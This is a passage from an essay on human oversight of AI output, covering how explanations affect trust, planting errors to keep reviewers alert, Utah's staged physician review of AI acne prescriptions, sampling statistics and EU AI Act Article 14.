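An explanation can help a person check an answer or just make the answer look competent. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes between how well an explanation reads, whether it helps the user, and whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. An explanation that reads well but does not reflect the model's process can give people unjustified confidence.

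Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on people who could not easily check the answer themselves. They showed 125 high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1 had answered them, and half the answers each person saw were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they judged correctly whether an answer was right. The third column follows from the published accuracy figures:

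| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of its reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures support a weaker claim. People who saw the full reasoning were just as accurate overall, because they accepted many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones. Only the arguments for and against clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers, which matters more where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. With 25 people in each group, differences of less than about ten points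 could be chance, and even the best groups did only ten points better than a coin toss.

People who thought they could solve the problem themselves got more from the model's reasoning, while those who couldn't did better with arguments on both sides. The analyst could therefore ask her assistant for the best case against holding the fund, which would take her a minute.

Sources seem to work better than explanations because people can check them outside the model. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. But a source helps only if it exists and someone opens it, and the Avianca brief cited invented cases.

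### Errors planted on purpose

Airport security has an established way to keep people alert to rare problems. Software inserts the image of a gun or knife into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. Screeners therefore see threats more often, and managers can measure how many each person catches. In a laboratory experiment published in 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

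An employer could do the same with AI output. In the earlier example, one answer in a hundred was wrong, and only about 7 per cent of the careful reader's doubts were justified. If her employer added two planted errors for every hundred answers, about 20 per cent of her doubts would be justified, so she would have more reason to act on them.

The results would also help estimate how many errors reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 70 per cent of planted errors and report seven real ones, there were probably about ten real errors, provided that the planted ones are equally hard to spot. An organisation could use the catch rate to decide how much AI work to give each reviewer. Tomašev and colleagues use the management term "span of control" for this, and consider it crucial to know how many AI agents one expert can oversee without tiring or making too many mistakes.

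So far planted errors have been mainly a research method. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put plausible falsehoods into a GPT-4 chatbot's answers while 77 people solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. People who avoided the falsehoods tended to read the task carefully first and to edit what they pasted. Those who adopted them copied whole sections, and sometimes accepted a false answer even after hesitating and asking the chatbot about it. Software could use such signs to interrupt only the people who need it, though this correlation does not show that slower reading would have helped them avoid the falsehoods.

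Planted errors have not been tested as a workplace safeguard for AI. The main danger is that one ends up in a real prescription or contract, so the system must withdraw it before anyone can act on it. Frequent tests might also make people distrust a sound system, leading to the disuse that Parasuraman and Riley described.

### Practice without the machine

Bainbridge's remedy for fading skill was to have operators take control regularly. Airlines have partly adopted it. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged them to have pilots fly by hand more often. Casner's simulator results suggest that practice should cover judgement as well as manual skills. For the analyst this would mean rating a fund from its raw figures and defending the rating to her manager.

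Nobody has tested scheduled practice as a remedy for skill loss from AI, and the Polish colonoscopy study gives a reason to doubt that it would work. If AI caused the fall in detection in that study, it did so even though the doctors worked without AI on many days. Working unaided may do little good unless doctors get feedback on their performance.

Practising without AI on real patients also means missing more adenomas. If AI raises the detection rate by eight percentage points, the average in randomised trials, and doctors work without it on one day in ten, then in about eight of every thousand patients they will miss adenomas they would have found with it. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid this. Hospitals have started to act without waiting for trials. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports on safeguards meant to preserve physicians' skills and independent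 judgement.

Juniors need more than occasional practice, because they have no earlier skill to maintain. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving them some tasks that an AI could do faster, so that they keep learning. The learning trials support this indirectly, since people learned less when the AI did the exercise for them. But the proposal is untested, and employers have a reason to avoid it, since a rival can hire the juniors they paid to train.

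### Utah's AI prescriptions

Organisations can also loosen their checks in stages, as a system proves reliable. Utah is trying this with Nolla Health, a New York company whose app began prescribing acne treatments to adults in Utah on 5 October 2026. Patients scan their faces and fill in their medical history, and the AI chooses from eight creams and gels. The task is narrow, and the likely side effects, such as redness and peeling, are mild.

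ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician checks a 10 per cent sample each month and every case involving a side effect or a referral to a doctor. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. It must also report adverse events within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI acne prescriptions in Utah start under review*.

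The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) keeps responsibility with the company, which may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that each prescription still carries a clinician's name, although no person writes it. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, doubts that AI practising on its own can meet the standards that apply to human doctors. After complaints that the state had not consulted Utah's medical licensing board about the Doctronic pilot, the board chose a physician to oversee Nolla's reviews.

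The agreement rate is the weak point, because in the first stage the physicians see the AI's prescription before they approve or reject it. A high rate could mean that the AI is right or that the physicians defer to it. Having them write their own prescriptions first for some of the patients could separate the two explanations.

Physicians also disagree with one another. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the AI's recommendations to renew. If agreement from either of two physicians counts, the figure is 97 per cent, so the same system would miss a 95 per cent target on the first measure and meet it on the second. For another renewal pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce requires over 98 per cent agreement on the first 250 cases and over 99 per cent on the next 1,000. If careful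 doctors differ on several cases in a hundred, even a faultless system might reach 99 per cent only with reviewers who tend to approve its recommendations.

### How many errors a sample catches

If a system makes mistakes in 1 per cent of cases, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases contains at least one is

chance = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

This assumes that the reviewer recognises every mistake. The last column assumes that reviewers recognise 70 per cent of them:

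| Cases in the sample | Chance of catching an error, perfect reviewer | Chance, reviewer who spots 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 50 | 39% | 30% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% |
| 300 | 95% | 88% |
| 500 | 99% | 97% |

If Nolla issued 300 prescriptions in a month, a physician would check 30 of them and have about a one-in-four chance of finding any mistake. At 3,000 a month, she would check 300 and almost certainly find one. A fixed percentage protects patients least when the service is small, so a minimum number of checked cases would be safer. Checking a sample also finds problems late, when up to a month of patients may already have the wrong cream.

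The earlier stages have similar limits. If physicians would disagree with the AI on 8 per cent of cases in the long run, it would still have an 18 per cent chance of reaching 95 per cent agreement on the first 100. If no serious adverse event occurs among 500 patients, the true rate could be as high as about one in 170. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but not for a drug that can kill. Utah's Doctronic pilot, which covers many more medicines, was still in its first stage after five months, with doctors reviewing every renewal.

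### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to build high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the machine, particularly when it makes recommendations for people to act on. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

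Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed during 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The experiments suggest that awareness is a weak safeguard, since clinicians followed wrong advice even after a warning or a course on evaluating AI output. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many of a system's errors its overseers catch. The rule for biometric identification is closer to a kind of structure that has been tested, because it specifies who checks and requires them to check separately.

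### When the machine is better than the reviewer

All these remedies assume that the reviewer can improve on the machine. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI and lowered performance when the AI was better.

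The Doctronic figures suggest how a reviewer can make a good system worse. The first physician objected to about nine of every hundred renewals the AI recommended. If the percentages refer to the same cases, a second physician agreed with the AI on about six of those nine. A rule that let any one reviewer block a renewal would then have stopped about six prescriptions that the second physician would have approved and about three that both physicians objected to. The AI may have influenced the second physician, so the first physician was not necessarily wrong about all six.

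A reviewer who is weaker than the machine can still help if she has information it lacks, or if a wrong "yes" does far more harm than a wrong "no". Neither reason justifies reviewing everything. In the Swedish MASAI trial, one radiologist read the mammograms that the AI rated low-risk and two read the high-risk ones, which cut the reading work by 44 per cent compared with having two radiologists read them all.

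Accountability is a separate reason to involve people, but it doesn't require them to approve each case. A company can be liable for its AI's prescriptions, and a doctor can hear a patient's complaint and change the treatment, even if neither reviewed the original decision. A clinician whose name is on every prescription but who is asked to check only one in ten has responsibility without much control, much like Bainbridge's operators.

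As machines improve, it also becomes harder to know when they are wrong. A physician's disagreement with the system is now evidence that the system made an error. Once the system is more accurate than the physician, most disagreements will be the physician's mistakes, and only results can show who was right. A biopsy, for example, shows whether a marked lump was cancer. Nolla's patients have weekly check-ins, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that those who aren't improving go to a clinician. A physician with an hour to spare might do more good by examining those patients than by rereading a random tenth of the prescriptions. The result of a legal strategy or a long-term investment may arrive years later or never, so the reviewer's judgement remains the only check, even if it is worse than the machine's.
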